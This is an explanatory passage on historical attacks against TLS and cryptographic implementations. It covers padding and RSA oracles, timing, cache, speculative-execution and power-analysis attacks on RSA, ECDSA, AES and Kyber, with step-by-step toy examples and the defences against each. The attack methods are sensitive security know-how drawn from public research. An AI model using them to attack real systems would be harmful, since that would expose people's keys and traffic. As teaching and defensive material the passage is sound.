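The attacker needs control of the network and a script running in the victim's browser, for example on a web page the victim has open. The script sends requests to the victim's bank, and the browser attaches the login cookie to each. The attacker adjusts the length of the requests so that the padding fills the whole last block, whose final byte must then be 15. He replaces this block with a copy of the block that contains the part of the cookie he wants. The server usually rejects the request, but about once in 256 attempts the copy decrypts to a block ending in 15. The server then discards the block as padding, finds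 the MAC correct and accepts the request, which lets the attacker compute one byte of the cookie. The script shifts the cookie by one position, and he starts on the next byte.

Even a server with perfectly uniform errors and timing would be vulnerable, because it can't hide that it has accepted a request. The researchers found no reasonable workaround and recommended turning SSL 3.0 off. The protocol was nearly 18 years old, but Google's public announcement, *This POODLE bites* (2014), noted that nearly all browsers still supported it. When a connection failed, browsers retried with an older version of the protocol, so an attacker could force them down to SSL 3.0 by blocking their first attempts.

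The DROWN attack exploited SSL 2.0, one version older still, even when the victim used only modern TLS. In *DROWN*, Aviram, Schinzel and colleagues (2016) recorded TLS connections and decrypted them with the help of a server that still accepted SSL 2.0 and had the same RSA key. SSL 2.0 included "export" ciphers, deliberately weakened to comply with US export rules, in which only 40 bits of the key were secret. The server decrypted any RSA message it received and immediately replied with something encrypted under the resulting key. An attacker could find that key by trying all 2^40 possibilities.

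The standard defence against Bleichenbacher's attack then helped the attacker. The server made up a new random key each time it received a badly formed message, but a well-formed message always gave the same key. The attacker could therefore tell whether a message was well formed by sending it twice and checking whether the key changed.

An attacker typically needed 1,000 recorded TLS connections, 40,000 connections to the server and 2^50 trial encryptions, and could expect to decrypt one of the recorded connections. The researchers carried out the attack against a 2,048-bit key in under eight hours, for $440 in rented computing. This is a lot of computation for a bypass, but it was all used to break 40-bit keys rather than to factor the 2,048-bit one. A bug in older versions of OpenSSL allowed a faster attack that took a minute on one processor.

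About 17% of HTTPS servers still supported SSL 2.0, but 33% were vulnerable because many owners used one key for several services. An old mail server could expose an up-to-date web server that used the same key. Six million servers still accepted SSL 2.0 twenty years after David Wagner and Bruce Schneier wrote, in 1996, that their own attacks on it "will be irrelevant in the long term", once servers stopped accepting it.

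### The same attack in 2017 and 2023

In *Return Of Bleichenbacher's Oracle Threat (ROBOT)*, Böck, Somorovsky and Young (2017) found that almost a third of the 100 most popular domains, including Facebook and PayPal, were vulnerable to Bleichenbacher's attack. A year earlier, Aviram and colleagues had written that all widely used TLS servers had countermeasures against it. Böck, Somorovsky and Young traced the fault to products from at least eight vendors and open-source projects, including Cisco, Citrix and F5. They demonstrated the attack by signing a message with facebook.com's private key without having the key.

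*Everlasting ROBOT* (Kario, 2023) described the Marvin attack, which uses only the time an implementation takes to decrypt, a kind of attack Bleichenbacher had foreseen. Kario used it against several implementations and showed that many others were vulnerable. His more sensitive statistical tests detected timing differences that earlier testing had missed.

Red Hat's *The Marvin Attack* lists the Linux kernel, the JavaScript platform Node.js and the cryptographic library Mbed TLS among the affected software. Some fixes for earlier versions of the same problem had not worked. M2Crypto, a library that lets Python programs use OpenSSL, was patched against Bleichenbacher timing attacks in 2020. Red Hat found the patch ineffective because the leak was in OpenSSL itself and could only be fixed there.

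### Why the flaw kept returning

Bleichenbacher had recommended in 1998 that protocols check a message's integrity immediately after decrypting it, and had pointed to OAEP, a newer RSA format designed to resist such attacks. TLS kept the old format up to version 1.2 so that browsers and servers of different ages could communicate. Each programmer therefore had to handle a bad message without revealing to outsiders that it was bad.

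Hiding whether a message decrypted correctly is hard. A program normally stops at an error and reports it, but here it must do neither. It must also avoid revealing the error through its timing, the way it closes the connection or the behaviour of any library it calls, because an attacker needs only one leak. Ordinary tests don't show the leak, because a leaking server handles honest visitors correctly, as Java did with genuine signatures. Developers could also repeat the mistake in each new TLS product. AlFardan and Paterson found that the CyaSSL library was still vulnerable to a padding attack published years before.

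OAEP alone would not have solved the problem. Vaudenay mentions that James Manger had already used a similar oracle against the version of the standard that introduced OAEP. A better format makes the attack harder, but a receiver can still leak information if it decrypts a message first and then reports on the contents.

People also misjudged which leaks attackers could use. TLS's designers knew about the timing difference behind Lucky Thirteen and left it in place. Nobody had yet measured it over a network, so the decision wasn't careless, but it considered only the attackers of the time, and the standard stayed in use while measurement improved.

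### Checking before looking

The lasting repair was to stop the server from acting on a plaintext until it has verified that the message is genuine. *Authenticated encryption* combines encryption and the integrity check in a single operation. In AES-GCM, the most common version, the sender computes an authentication tag over the encrypted data. The receiver checks the tag first and discards the message if the tag is wrong. An attacker without the key can't produce a valid tag for an altered message, except by an extremely lucky guess, so all his altered messages fail at this check and the reply doesn't depend on the plaintext. AES-GCM also needs no padding.

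Vaudenay had proposed checking authenticity before padding in his original paper. He first thought authentication was excessive for this purpose, but changed his mind when David Wagner showed him an attack on a simpler fix. In *Side-Channel Attacks on Symmetric Encryption Schemes*, Black and Urtubia (2002) found that several other popular kinds of padding failed in the same way, and they also recommended authenticated encryption. TLS didn't offer authenticated encryption until version 1.2, and a survey of 200,000 websites found that only 11.4% supported that version in January 2013.

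TLS 1.3, released in 2018, made authenticated encryption compulsory and dropped CBC. It also dropped the exchange in which the browser sends a secret encrypted with RSA. A TLS 1.3 server therefore uses its RSA key, if it has one, only to sign, and doesn't decrypt the RSA messages that Bleichenbacher's attack depends on. According to *Crypto Groundhog Day* (2022), this "finally closes the door (hopefully)" on the attack.

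Many servers that support TLS 1.3 also accept older versions, often with the same RSA key. Böck and colleagues, who ran the 2017 scan *ROBOT*, warned in slides for a talk that a vulnerable older version might then endanger TLS 1.3 connections too. The attacker would use the older version as an oracle to forge a signature, then present it in a TLS 1.3 connection to impersonate the server. He would have to be quick, since a browser won't wait for hours. But Aviram and colleagues had found a variant of DROWN against QUIC, a Google protocol of the time, in which one forged signature let the attacker impersonate a server indefinitely. Böck and colleagues recommended abandoning both the RSA key exchange and the old format.

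Changes to TLS also don't protect other software that decrypts RSA messages or uses CBC. Several of the flaws on Red Hat's list have identifiers from 2024, and Red Hat reports that it has found many more vulnerable implementations since it published the Marvin attack. Most applications that rely on OpenSSL have received workarounds rather than complete fixes. Those that keep their keys on smart cards or in hardware security modules, separate devices built to protect keys, may still be vulnerable. These devices do the decryption themselves, so patching the surrounding software doesn't change how long they take or which errors they return.

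## Keys revealed by how long a computation takes

The Lucky Thirteen and Marvin attacks recovered plaintext by using small timing differences to find out whether a message was well formed. Timing can also reveal the private key. A computer takes slightly longer to decrypt or sign with some numbers than with others, and with enough measurements an attacker can work out the key from these times.

### Squaring, multiplying and counting 1s

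An RSA device that raises a number to its private exponent by squaring and multiplying does an extra multiplication for each 1 after the first in the exponent's binary form. For 31, or 11111 in binary, it does four squarings and four multiplications, but for 16, or 10000, it does only four squarings. The more 1s the exponent contains, the longer the calculation takes.

The total time a computation takes seems to leak little about the key. According to Cloudflare's *No, AI did not break post-quantum cryptography* (2023), an attacker who can time only the full run learns only the number of 1s in the key. For DES, an older cipher with 56-bit keys, that number reveals less than 4 bits of information on average.

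That figure comes from the cryptographer Paul Kocher's *Timing Attacks on Implementations of Diffie-Hellman, RSA, DSS, and Other Systems* (1996). Kocher went on to show that an attacker can learn far more by timing the full run for many different values of x. Each multiplication takes a slightly different time depending on the numbers in it, and those numbers depend on x and the key.

### Guessing a bit and checking the guess

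Kocher's attacker knows x, n and how the device's software works, and measures how long each calculation takes. The attack requires the device to use the same private exponent every time. The attacker finds the exponent one bit at a time, in the order the device processes them.

1. He already knows the first few bits, so for each x he can repeat the device's calculation up to that point.
2. He guesses that the next bit is 1. The device would then multiply by x, and he works out how long that multiplication would take for each x.
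3. He subtracts the predicted times from the measured totals.
4. If the spread of the results shrinks, the guess was right. If it grows, the bit is 0.

Here is an example with four messages and made-up times in microseconds. The last row gives the variance, the average squared distance from the mean.

| Message | Predicted time | Total if the bit is 1 | After subtracting | Total if the bit is 0 | After subtracting |
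|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 110 | 100 | 100 | 90 |
| B | 12 | 113 | 101 | 101 | 89 |
| C | 10 | 111 | 101 | 101 | 91 |
| D | 12 | 112 | 100 | 100 | 88 |
| Variance | | 1.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.25 |

Subtracting the multiplication's time from the total reduces the variation if the device did the multiplication. Otherwise it adds variation, because the subtracted time is unrelated to the total.

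The attacker can also detect a wrong guess, because it makes him predict the later steps from the wrong numbers and the variance stops shrinking. He can then go back and try the other value.

Kocher tested the guessing step on RSAREF, a cryptographic library of the time, running on a 120 MHz Pentium. One multiplication took about 1,168 microseconds with a standard deviation of 12, and a whole calculation with a 256-bit exponent took about 420,000 microseconds with a standard deviation of 235. The attacker was therefore looking for the effect of a single step in a total that varied about twenty times as much. If the calculation has w steps, of which the attacker has guessed b, and he has j timings, Kocher's formula gives the chance that a correct guess beats one with a mistake in its latest step as

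Φ(√(j / 2(w − b))),

where Φ(a) is the probability that a standard normal variable is less than a. RSAREF processes the exponent two bits at a time, so w was 127, not counting the first step. With 250 timings the formula predicts success 84% of the time at the first guess, and Kocher observed 88.5%. With 2,500 timings it predicts 99.9%.

The number of timing measurements needed is proportional to the length of the exponent, so doubling the key length only doubles the number of measurements.

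### How many measurements it takes

Suppose an attacker wants to know which of two requests keeps a server busy for longer. Their average times differ by Δ, and individual measurements scatter around each average with standard deviation σ. If he times each request n times, each average has an error of about σ/√n, and the difference between the two averages has an error of about σ√(2/n). He wants Δ to be z times as large as this error. Solving for n gives

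n ≈ 2(zσ/Δ)²

measurements in each group. With z = 3, he picks the wrong request as the slower one about once in 740 comparisons.

For example, suppose the difference is 100 nanoseconds and the noise is 10 microseconds, a hundred times larger. Then zσ/Δ = 3 × 100 = 300, and n = 2 × 300² = 180,000. At a thousand requests a second, measuring both groups takes six minutes. Detecting a difference of 1 nanosecond would take 10,000 times as many measurements, or about six weeks at the same rate.

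Adding random delays makes a timing attack much harder, because the number of measurements needed grows roughly with the square of the timing noise, but it is still a poor defence. Kocher considered a device whose timings have a standard deviation of 10 milliseconds and which an attacker can break with 1,000 measurements. A random delay with a standard deviation of one second would raise this to about 10 million. He thought that was probably more than most attackers could gather, but cryptographers don't usually accept a safety factor of 10 million. The added delay would also have to average several seconds.

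Averaging reduces only errors that vary at random from one measurement to the next. If the attacker times one request repeatedly on a quiet morning and the other on a busy afternoon, the extra load affects the whole second group, and more measurements make him more confident of a wrong answer. He can avoid this by alternating the requests. A few very late packets can also distort an average, so it is often better to compare medians or the fastest replies. *Web Timing Attacks Made Practical* (Morgan and Morgan, 2015) reports that the best test in earlier research on network timing compared the lower end of each group's times.

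Averaging doesn't help the attacker if the timing difference Δ is zero, which is the goal of constant-time code. It also fails if the owner replaces the key before the attacker has enough measurements.

### A private key from half a mile away

Kocher's attack suited smart cards and other simple devices. Many people believed that web servers were safe because handling many requests at once would hide small timing differences. Common RSA software also does its arithmetic separately modulo the two secret primes, p and q. An attacker who doesn't know the primes can't repeat the calculation to predict how long its steps will take.

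Brumley and Boneh (2003), in *Remote Timing Attacks are Practical*, got around both obstacles. They attacked OpenSSL 0.9.7 on an Apache web server in another building on their campus, about half a mile away and behind three routers. They recovered the primes by sending the server numbers near q, the smaller prime, and measuring how its response time changed.

When OpenSSL reduced a product modulo q, it sometimes did one extra subtraction. These subtractions were frequent when the attacker's number g was just below q and almost disappeared when g was just above q, because the remainder of g divided by q was then tiny. But a tiny remainder also slowed multiplication, because OpenSSL used a fast method for numbers of equal length and a slower one for numbers of unequal length. Which effect was larger depended on which bit the attacker was looking for, but the time usually changed noticeably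 as g passed q.

The attacker can therefore search for q one binary digit at a time. Suppose n = 143, whose smaller prime q is 11, or 1011 in binary, and the attacker knows that q has four binary digits.

1. He compares 8 (1000) with 12 (1100). The times differ, so q lies between them and its second digit is 0.
2. He compares 8 (1000) with 10 (1010). The times are nearly the same, so both are below q and its third digit is 1.
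3. That leaves 10 and 11, and only 11 divides 143.

For each comparison, the researchers opened a TLS connection and sent their number in place of the browser's encrypted secret. The server treated it like any other badly formed message and eventually sent an alert. The defence against Bleichenbacher's attack did not protect the key, because the researchers needed only the server's response time.

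A single reply gave a weak signal, so they sent 400 neighbouring numbers for each g and timed each seven times. The repetitions reduced the noise from the network, and the neighbours made the timing difference larger. Each digit took 2 × 400 × 7 = 5,600 queries. For a 1,024-bit key, q has 512 digits, but the first 256 are enough because Coppersmith's method supplies the rest. The attack therefore needed 1,433,600 queries and typically took about two hours. Unlike Bleichenbacher's attack, this attack revealed the private key.

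The signal also depended on details that few administrators would know about. When the OpenSSL library was compiled without optimisation, the attack recovered the key in fewer than 359,000 queries. In another test, adding six instructions that did nothing reversed the direction of the timing difference for one digit. Brumley and Boneh concluded that a developer who tests a program and finds no leak can't assume the next version will be safe.

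Distance offered some protection against the attack, which Crosby, Riedi and Wallach describe in *Opportunities and Limits of Remote Timing Attacks* as effective on a local network but ineffective across the Internet. They found that an attacker could measure times to within 15 to 100 microseconds across the Internet and to within about 100 nanoseconds on a local network.

A later method largely avoids this limit. According to the InfoconDB abstract for the 2021 talk *Timeless Timing Attacks*, researchers could detect differences of 100 nanoseconds over any Internet connection. The attacker puts two requests in one packet, so that they arrive together, and sees which reply comes back first. Both requests have the same network delay, so the attacker has no network noise to average out, though the server's own noise remains. The method works only if the server processes both requests at the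 same time.

### Blinding

The usual repair, called *blinding*, prevents the attacker from knowing which number the server is computing with. Kocher proposed it in his original paper, adapting an existing technique for signatures. The server multiplies the hidden plaintext by a random factor, much as Bleichenbacher's attacker does.

With the toy key n = 77, e = 7 and d = 43, suppose a server receives the ciphertext 51. It picks a random number, 3, and multiplies 51 by the encryption of 3, which gives 41. It decrypts 41 to get 6, then divides by 3 to get the message, 2. Even if the attacker chose 51 himself, the server does the slow calculation on 41, which he couldn't predict. The times he measures still vary, but he can't work out what times to expect for a guessed key and compare them.

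Brumley and Boneh reported that blinding slows the server by 2% to 10%. OpenSSL 0.9.7 already included blinding as an option, but common applications, including the one they attacked, didn't turn it on. OpenSSL enabled it by default starting with version 0.9.7b, and their attack failed against that version.

Blinding needs a fresh random number each time, because a reused one may leak through timing. Kocher also noted that blinding doesn't provably prevent timing attacks. For instance, the average time still reveals roughly how many 1s the exponent contains. To hide this, the device can add a random multiple of (p − 1)(q − 1) to the exponent before each calculation. For n = 77, (p − 1)(q − 1) is 60, so the exponents 43 and 103 give the same answer through different series of steps.

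### Smart cards that sign faster with short nonces

ECDSA signatures are at risk when timing leaks information about the nonce k. Many programs compute kG in a loop that starts at the first 1 in k and runs once for each binary digit. On a common 256-bit curve, about half of all nonces have 256 binary digits, a quarter have 255, an eighth have 254, and so on. A shorter nonce takes fewer iterations, so an unusually fast signature suggests that k is short.

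The timing reveals only a few bits of the nonce k, a number the device uses for just one signature. But the equation s = (h + rd)/k links every nonce to the same private key d, so a technique called lattice reduction can combine the leaked bits from many signatures to find d.

*Minerva* (2020), by Jančár, Sedláček and colleagues, reported this leak in a certified smart card, the Athena IDProtect, and in five cryptographic libraries, including Java's. The leak in one library, wolfSSL, was probably too small to exploit. CRoCS's *Minerva*, their research group's website about the attack, describes how they recovered a card's private key from 2,100 signatures with an ordinary card reader and a laptop. The attack took about 30 minutes, most of it spent collecting signatures. Those conditions may have been favourable, since the group tells users of its demonstration program to expect to need 10,000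 to 25,000 signatures.

Each round of the card's loop took about 372 microseconds, and the noise had a standard deviation of about 451. By the sampling rule, with z = 3, an attacker would need about 27 measurements of each of two nonces to tell which was one digit longer. But every signature uses a new nonce, so the attacker gets only one measurement of each. The researchers therefore sorted the signatures by speed and used the known proportions of nonce lengths to guess how long each nonce was. Among 2,000 signatures, about 1,000 should have full-length nonces and 500 should have nonces one digit shorter, so the fastest few dozen probably have the shortest nonces. Some of these guesses are wrong, so the methods for finding the key have to tolerate errors.

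Better analysis also reduced the number of measurements needed. In an attack called TPM-FAIL, another team had timed signatures from trusted platform modules, the security chips in many computers, and needed about 40,000 signatures to find a key. Jančár and colleagues found the key with 900 signatures from the same data.

The card's chip had passed certification under two schemes, FIPS 140-2 and Common Criteria. FIPS 140-2 did not require laboratories to test resistance to side channels. The Common Criteria documents described a secure and a fast version of the signing function, and warned that the fast one "must not be used for secure data". NXP, which had bought Athena, confirmed to the researchers that the card used the fast one.

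One repair is to make all nonces the same length. If n is the number of distinct multiples of G, adding n to the nonce k doesn't change the point kG. For n = 13, a signer can replace a nonce of 9 with 9 + 13 = 22, or a nonce of 2 with 2 + 26 = 28. Both replacements have five binary digits. Running the loop a fixed number of times isn't always enough. The developers of the library libgcrypt found that their program still skipped work during the leading zeros, because adding the point at infinity to another point is trivial.

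Jančár and colleagues reported that newer versions of all the affected software had fixed the leak, but cards already in use remained vulnerable because updating them is often almost impossible. CRoCS later added another library, GnuTLS, to its list, with a flaw identifier from 2024.

### A division in post-quantum code

Kyber, a method for agreeing on a shared key, is meant to resist quantum computers. NIST chose it in 2022 and has since standardised it as ML-KEM. The programmers who wrote its official reference code knew about timing attacks and avoided branches and memory accesses that depend on secrets. In *KyberSlash*, Bernstein, Bhargavan and colleagues (2025) found that the November 2023 version still leaked the secret key through the time it took to divide secret numbers by 3,329.

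The first of these divisions comes at the end of decryption. At that point, each bit of the message is represented by a noisy number t between 0 and 3,328. A t near 1,665 means 1, and a t near either end of the range means 0. The program doubles t, adds 1,664, divides by 3,329, drops the fraction and keeps the last binary digit. If t = 1,700, it divides 5,064 by 3,329 and gets 1. If t = 50, it divides 1,764 by 3,329 and gets 0.

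Processors often take longer to divide some numbers than others. Compilers, which translate source code into a processor's instructions, usually replace division by a fixed number with a faster multiplication, so programmers could reasonably expect these timing differences not to matter. But gcc, a common compiler, generally keeps the division when told to make the program small, a setting often used for small devices. The same source code could therefore be safe on one machine and leak information on another. In 1996, Kocher had already listed division instructions and compiler optimisations among the causes of timing differences.

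To exploit the leak on a Raspberry Pi 2, a small computer, the researchers prepared ciphertexts that made one value of t depend on a single number s from the secret key. In the smallest version of Kyber, s is between −3 and 3. For one such ciphertext, t was 208 − 72s.

- If s = 3, the result is −8, which is equivalent to 3,321 modulo 3,329. The program then divides 8,306.
- If s is anything else, t is between 64 and 424, and the program divides a number between 1,792 and 2,512.

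On this machine, a division takes at least 20 processor cycles (about 22 nanoseconds) longer when the number being divided is 3,329 or more, so a slow decryption means that s = 3. The attacker identifies the other values of s by replacing 72 with other multipliers, and repeats the procedure for each of the 512 numbers in the key. Using a program running on the same processor, the researchers recovered the whole key in all ten attempts, each taking two to four hours.

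The second leak was in a safeguard that lets Kyber reject altered ciphertexts without revealing anything about them. After decrypting a message, Kyber encrypts the result again and compares it with the ciphertext it received. This second encryption also involved dividing by 3,329. The researchers arranged for the decrypted message to be one of two known messages, depending on a number in the secret key, and chose a pair that took different times to encrypt. They could then tell from the encryption time which message the device had obtained.

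On a simple Arm Cortex-M4 chip that counted its own cycles, the attack used 6,144 decryptions and succeeded in all ten attempts. It took about four minutes, including 33 seconds for the decryptions. It also worked when a separate device did the timing. On the more complex Cortex-A55, the only attempt succeeded with about 37 million decryptions.

The first leak disturbed their measurements of the second. Averaging repeated measurements of one ciphertext didn't remove the disturbance, because it was the same every time they sent that ciphertext. They had to average over several different pairs of messages.

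The maintainers whom the researchers had notified quickly patched their libraries. The researchers then adapted a checking tool to look for instructions that handle secrets and vary in duration, ran it on more than 1,000 implementations of cryptographic algorithms, and found other potential leaks. Even a compiler that turns every division into a multiplication doesn't guarantee constant timing. According to the FAQ on the *KyberSlash* website, multiplication also takes a variable time on some processors, often in ways that the manufacturer has not documented.

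## Keys revealed by caches, power use and induced faults

An attacker who times a whole decryption over a network has to infer its steps from the total time. With closer access, the attacker can observe the steps themselves. A program on the same machine can find out which parts of memory the victim has just used, and someone holding the device can record its power use or make it miscalculate. These attacks often need far fewer measurements, but the attacker must first run code on the machine or get physically close to it.

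### Watching a program through the cache

Main memory is slow compared with a processor, so the processor keeps copies of recently used data in a small, fast memory called a cache. Tromer, Osvik and Shamir (2009), in *Efficient Cache Attacks on AES, and Countermeasures*, put a read from the fastest cache at about 0.3 nanoseconds and a read from main memory at 50 to 150 nanoseconds. The cache holds data in lines, typically of 64 bytes, and all the programs on a processor compete for the space. The operating system stops one program from reading another's data, but a program can still time its own reads, and those times depend on what other programs have recently done.

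Programs often share memory as well. If two users run the same software, the operating system usually keeps one read-only copy of the code for both. Some cloud servers also merge identical memory from different virtual machines, the simulated computers that customers rent.

Yarom and Falkner (2014), in *FLUSH+RELOAD*, used this sharing to spy on GnuPG, a free encryption program. GnuPG decrypted RSA messages by squaring and multiplying, so the order of the operations gave away the private exponent. The code for multiplying sat at a known place in shared memory, and the spy program monitored it like this:

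1. It flushed the line containing that code from the cache, using an instruction that Intel processors let any program run.
2. It waited briefly.
3. It read the line and timed the read. On one test machine, a read from main memory took about 280 processor cycles and a read from the nearest cache took 44. If the read took fewer than 120 cycles, GnuPG had run the multiplication code in the meantime and brought it back into the cache.

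The spy program checked three cache lines every 2,500 processor cycles, one each for the code that squares, multiplies and takes the remainder. A hundred checks revealed thirteen bits of the exponent, 0110011010011.

From a single signature or decryption, the spy program recovered an average of 98.7% of the exponent's bits when it ran under the same operating system as the victim, and 96.7% when the two ran in separate virtual machines. These averages seem to come from whichever of the two test computers gave the spy worse results. On the other computer, under a single operating system, the spy missed between one and two bits out of about 2,045, and a third of its recordings had no errors. The spy missed different bits each time, so Yarom and Falkner concluded that an attacker who observed two signatures could recover the whole key.

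The attacker needs no special privileges, but the spy program must run on the same physical processor as the victim's program and share its code. Yarom and Falkner tested the attack on otherwise idle machines, and a busy server would add noise. The attack would have failed if several copies of GnuPG had been running together, because the spy program couldn't distinguish between them. A shorter key would have been harder to steal, because each multiplication would have finished before the spy program could check for it.

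GnuPG's developers responded by making the program multiply at every step and discard the result when the digit was 0. Yarom and Falkner expected this to stop their attack but not every other cache attack, because how the program used its data still depended on the key.

### AES tables

The fastest software versions of AES looked up precomputed results in tables instead of doing the cipher's arithmetic. *Cache attacks and Countermeasures* (Osvik, Shamir and Tromer, 2005) showed that these lookups reveal the key. In the first round of AES, the program XORs each byte of the plaintext with a byte of the key and uses the result as a position in a table. An attacker who knows the plaintext and learns the position can XOR the two to get the key byte.

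The attacker can see only which cache line the program read. A line holds 16 of the table's 256 entries, so he learns the first four bits of the entry's eight-bit position. If the plaintext byte is 200 (11001000 in binary) and the program reads an entry from 48 to 63, whose positions all begin with 0011, the key byte begins with 1100 XOR 0011 = 1111.

The later rounds complicate this because one encryption looks up 36 entries in each of the main tables, which touches most of a table's 16 lines whatever the key is. The attacker therefore looks for lines that the program did not touch. All 36 random lookups miss a given line with probability (15/16)^36, or about one time in ten. If the key byte began with 1111, every encryption with 200 as the plaintext byte in that position would read from entries 48 to 63, so a single encryption that doesn't touch the line holding those entries rules out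 1111. After enough encryptions, only the correct value for those four bits is left. Real measurements are noisy, so the attacker compares averages. The second-round lookups then reveal the other half of each byte.

This attack doesn't need shared memory. The attacker fills the cache with his own data, triggers an encryption and times how long it takes to read his data back. Slow reads show where AES has pushed his data out.

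Tromer and colleagues tried their cache attack on dm-crypt, which encrypts disks under Linux. They recovered the full key from 800 writes to a file, with 65 milliseconds of measurement and three seconds of analysis. Any user allowed to write to one file on the disk could have obtained the key that protected everyone's files. When they attacked the OpenSSL library by itself, 300 encryptions were enough. Daniel Bernstein had independently devised an attack that times the whole encryption, but when Tromer and colleagues tried it on dm-crypt, they found no signal in ten hours.

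In one variant, the attacker only reads his own memory while someone else encrypts. This recovered parts of the key without the plaintext or the ciphertext, which would be impossible for an attacker limited to the black-box model.

A version of AES that uses only arithmetic and logic would have been immune but slow. According to Tromer and colleagues, the speed of the table version was a major reason this cipher won the AES competition. Many processors now have built-in AES instructions that don't use tables.

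### Careful code on newer processors

Cryptographers defend against attacks like these with constant-time code, whose branches and memory addresses don't depend on secrets. This defense assumes that the processor reads only the addresses the program tells it to and takes the same time whatever values it processes. Researchers have since found processors that violate each of these assumptions.

The first problem is *speculative execution*. A processor that reaches a branch often has to wait for the data that determines which path to take. It predicts the path, continues along it, and discards the results if the prediction was wrong. This had already caused errors in Yarom and Falkner's 2014 attack on GnuPG. While GnuPG was still testing a digit of the key, the processor sometimes fetched the code for the next squaring, and the spy program recorded a squaring that hadn't happened.

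In January 2018 a group that included Paul Kocher announced Spectre, an attack that deliberately provokes this behaviour. Suppose a program checks that a requested position is inside a list before reading it, the kind of check that was missing in Heartbleed.

1. The attacker makes many valid requests, so the processor comes to predict that the check will pass.
2. He requests a position beyond the end of the list, where the program keeps a secret byte, say 83.
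3. Before the check finishes, the processor reads the 83 and uses it to look up entry 83 in a second list.
4. The check fails and the processor discards both values. But entry 83 is still in the cache.
5. The attacker times reads of the second list's entries, for example with Flush+Reload, and finds that entry 83 is fast.

The program's source code is correct, and the program as written never reads the secret. The attacker generally needs to run code on the victim's machine, though in one demonstration that code was the kind of script found in web pages.

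Hertzbleed, which another group published in 2022, exploits the way processors manage power. A modern processor lowers its clock speed when it draws too much power, and the power it draws depends partly on the numbers it is handling. Two calculations with the same number of cycles can therefore take different amounts of time. The researchers recovered keys from constant-time implementations of SIKE, a post-quantum method that NIST was then considering, by sending requests over a network and timing the replies, without running code on the machine or attaching a probe to it. Cloudflare says this happens only "when the planets align", because the underlying power signal has to be unusually strong.

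The GoFetch attack of 2024 extracted keys from implementations of RSA, Diffie–Hellman key exchange and two post-quantum algorithms, including Kyber, on Apple's M-series chips. It exploited the prefetcher, the part of a processor that loads data into the cache before a program needs it. Most prefetchers use only the pattern of addresses a program has accessed. Apple's also examined the data itself, and if a value looked like a memory address, it loaded whatever was stored there. The attacker sends the victim inputs chosen so that an intermediate result looks like an address only if a certain bit of the key is 1, then checks the cache to see whether the prefetcher acted on it. Constant-time code never uses a secret as an address, but the prefetcher could still treat a value that depended on the key as one. The attack required running an ordinary program on the same computer.

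### Power analysis

Hertzbleed measures power indirectly, but an attacker who has the device can measure it with an oscilloscope. A chip uses more power when more of its gates switch. In Cloudflare's example, adding 127 and 64 takes more energy than adding 64 and 64.

A power trace, a recording of a device's power use over time, can show which of RSA's operations are squarings and which are multiplications. Designers can prevent this by making the two operations look alike. In 1999 Paul Kocher, Joshua Jaffe and Benjamin Jun described *differential power analysis*, which exploits much smaller differences in power use caused by the data being processed. Against a smart card that encrypts with AES, it works as follows.

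1. The attacker records a power trace for each of many known messages.
2. He guesses one byte of the key. For each message, he uses the guess to predict one bit of an intermediate result.
3. He puts the traces with a predicted 1 in one group and those with a predicted 0 in another, and averages each group.
4. If the guess is right, the averages differ at the moment when the card handles that bit. If it is wrong, the grouping is close to random and the averages are nearly equal.

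Here are made-up readings for four messages at that moment.

| Message | Power | Bit predicted by the right guess | Bit predicted by a wrong guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 53 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 49 | 0 | 1 |
| C | 52 | 1 | 0 |
| D | 50 | 0 | 0 |

The averages are 52.5 and 49.5 under the right guess, and both are 51 under the wrong one. Real traces are much noisier, and the number of traces needed grows with the square of the noise, as it does for timings.

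The attacker can test each key byte separately. A 128-bit key has 16 bytes with 256 possible values each, so he tests 16 × 256 = 4,096 guesses instead of 2^128 keys.

An attacker who can choose the inputs can avoid most of the statistics. Shamir described an attack on RSA that needs only two power traces, one for a number x and one for −x modulo n. With n = 77, these could be 2 and 75. They look unrelated in binary, but their squares both leave remainder 4 when divided by 77. After a squaring, the two calculations hold the same number, so the traces match if the next step is also a squaring. A multiplication makes the numbers differ again, so the traces differ during the multiplication and the squaring right after it. The attacker lines up the traces, marks the steps that match as squarings, and reads the stretches that differ as multiplications, each followed by a squaring. This sequence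 gives the attacker the private exponent, even if squaring and multiplying look the same in a single trace.

Power analysis usually requires physical access, though not always to the inside of the machine. Shamir's slides show the signal from an OpenSSL decryption in the power from a computer's USB socket. They also show the sound a computer makes while GnuPG signs.

The common defence is *masking*, which splits a secret into random shares and computes on each separately. For example, a device can replace the byte 83 with 200 and 155, because 200 XOR 155 = 83. It picks the first share at random each time, so neither share alone reveals anything about the secret. The attacker has to combine information from both, and the noise in each makes that harder. Adding more shares makes the attack harder still but slows the computation. Cloudflare notes that a masked device still leaks, especially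 where it creates or recombines the shares, and that what matters is how hard the leak is to use.

### Deep learning against a masked Kyber

In early 2023 a news article reported that AI had helped crack the post-quantum encryption algorithm Kyber. The article described a power attack by Elena Dubrova, Kalle Ngo and Joel Gärtner on a masked implementation they had written themselves. Cloudflare and two specialists in machine learning for side channels published a detailed rebuttal. Cloudflare had already deployed Kyber and so had an interest in defending it, but it based its case on the three researchers' own figures.

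The attack targets the step in which Kyber re-encrypts a decrypted message to check for tampering. The program turns each bit of the 256-bit message into a number, 1,665 for a 1 and 0 for a 0. It first makes a string of sixteen 1s or sixteen 0s, and handling the 1s takes a little more power. Researchers had pointed out the weakness of this pattern in 2016 and warned about it for masked Kyber in 2020.

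The researchers trained neural networks, programs that learn patterns from examples, on 150,000 power traces with known answers. They trained a network for two shares, used it as the starting point for three, and so on up to six. They also altered the ciphertext between measurements to move bits of the message into positions where they leaked more.

| Shares | Traces of the target | Chance of recovering the shared key |
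|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.12% |
| 2 | 4 | 78% |
| 6 | 4 | 0.5% |
| 6 | 20 | 87% |

The last row is significant because designers might have hoped that six shares would resist the attack for longer. But the conditions were favorable to the attacker. The chip ran at 24 MHz, about a hundredth of the speed of a typical laptop processor. The training traces were split equally among five different numbers of shares, and few real devices would let an attacker choose how many shares to use. All the training traces also used the same key pair, whereas programs that agree on a key with Kyber normally make a new pair for each connection.

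The attack used a neural network to recover bits that a particular program leaked through a particular chip's power use. It found no weakness in the mathematical problem behind Kyber, and it would not work on the messages that Kyber sends over a network, because they don't contain this leakage. Researchers had used machine learning on power traces since about 2010, and deep learning since 2016. These methods help them extract the leaked bits from fewer traces.

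### A factor from one wrong signature

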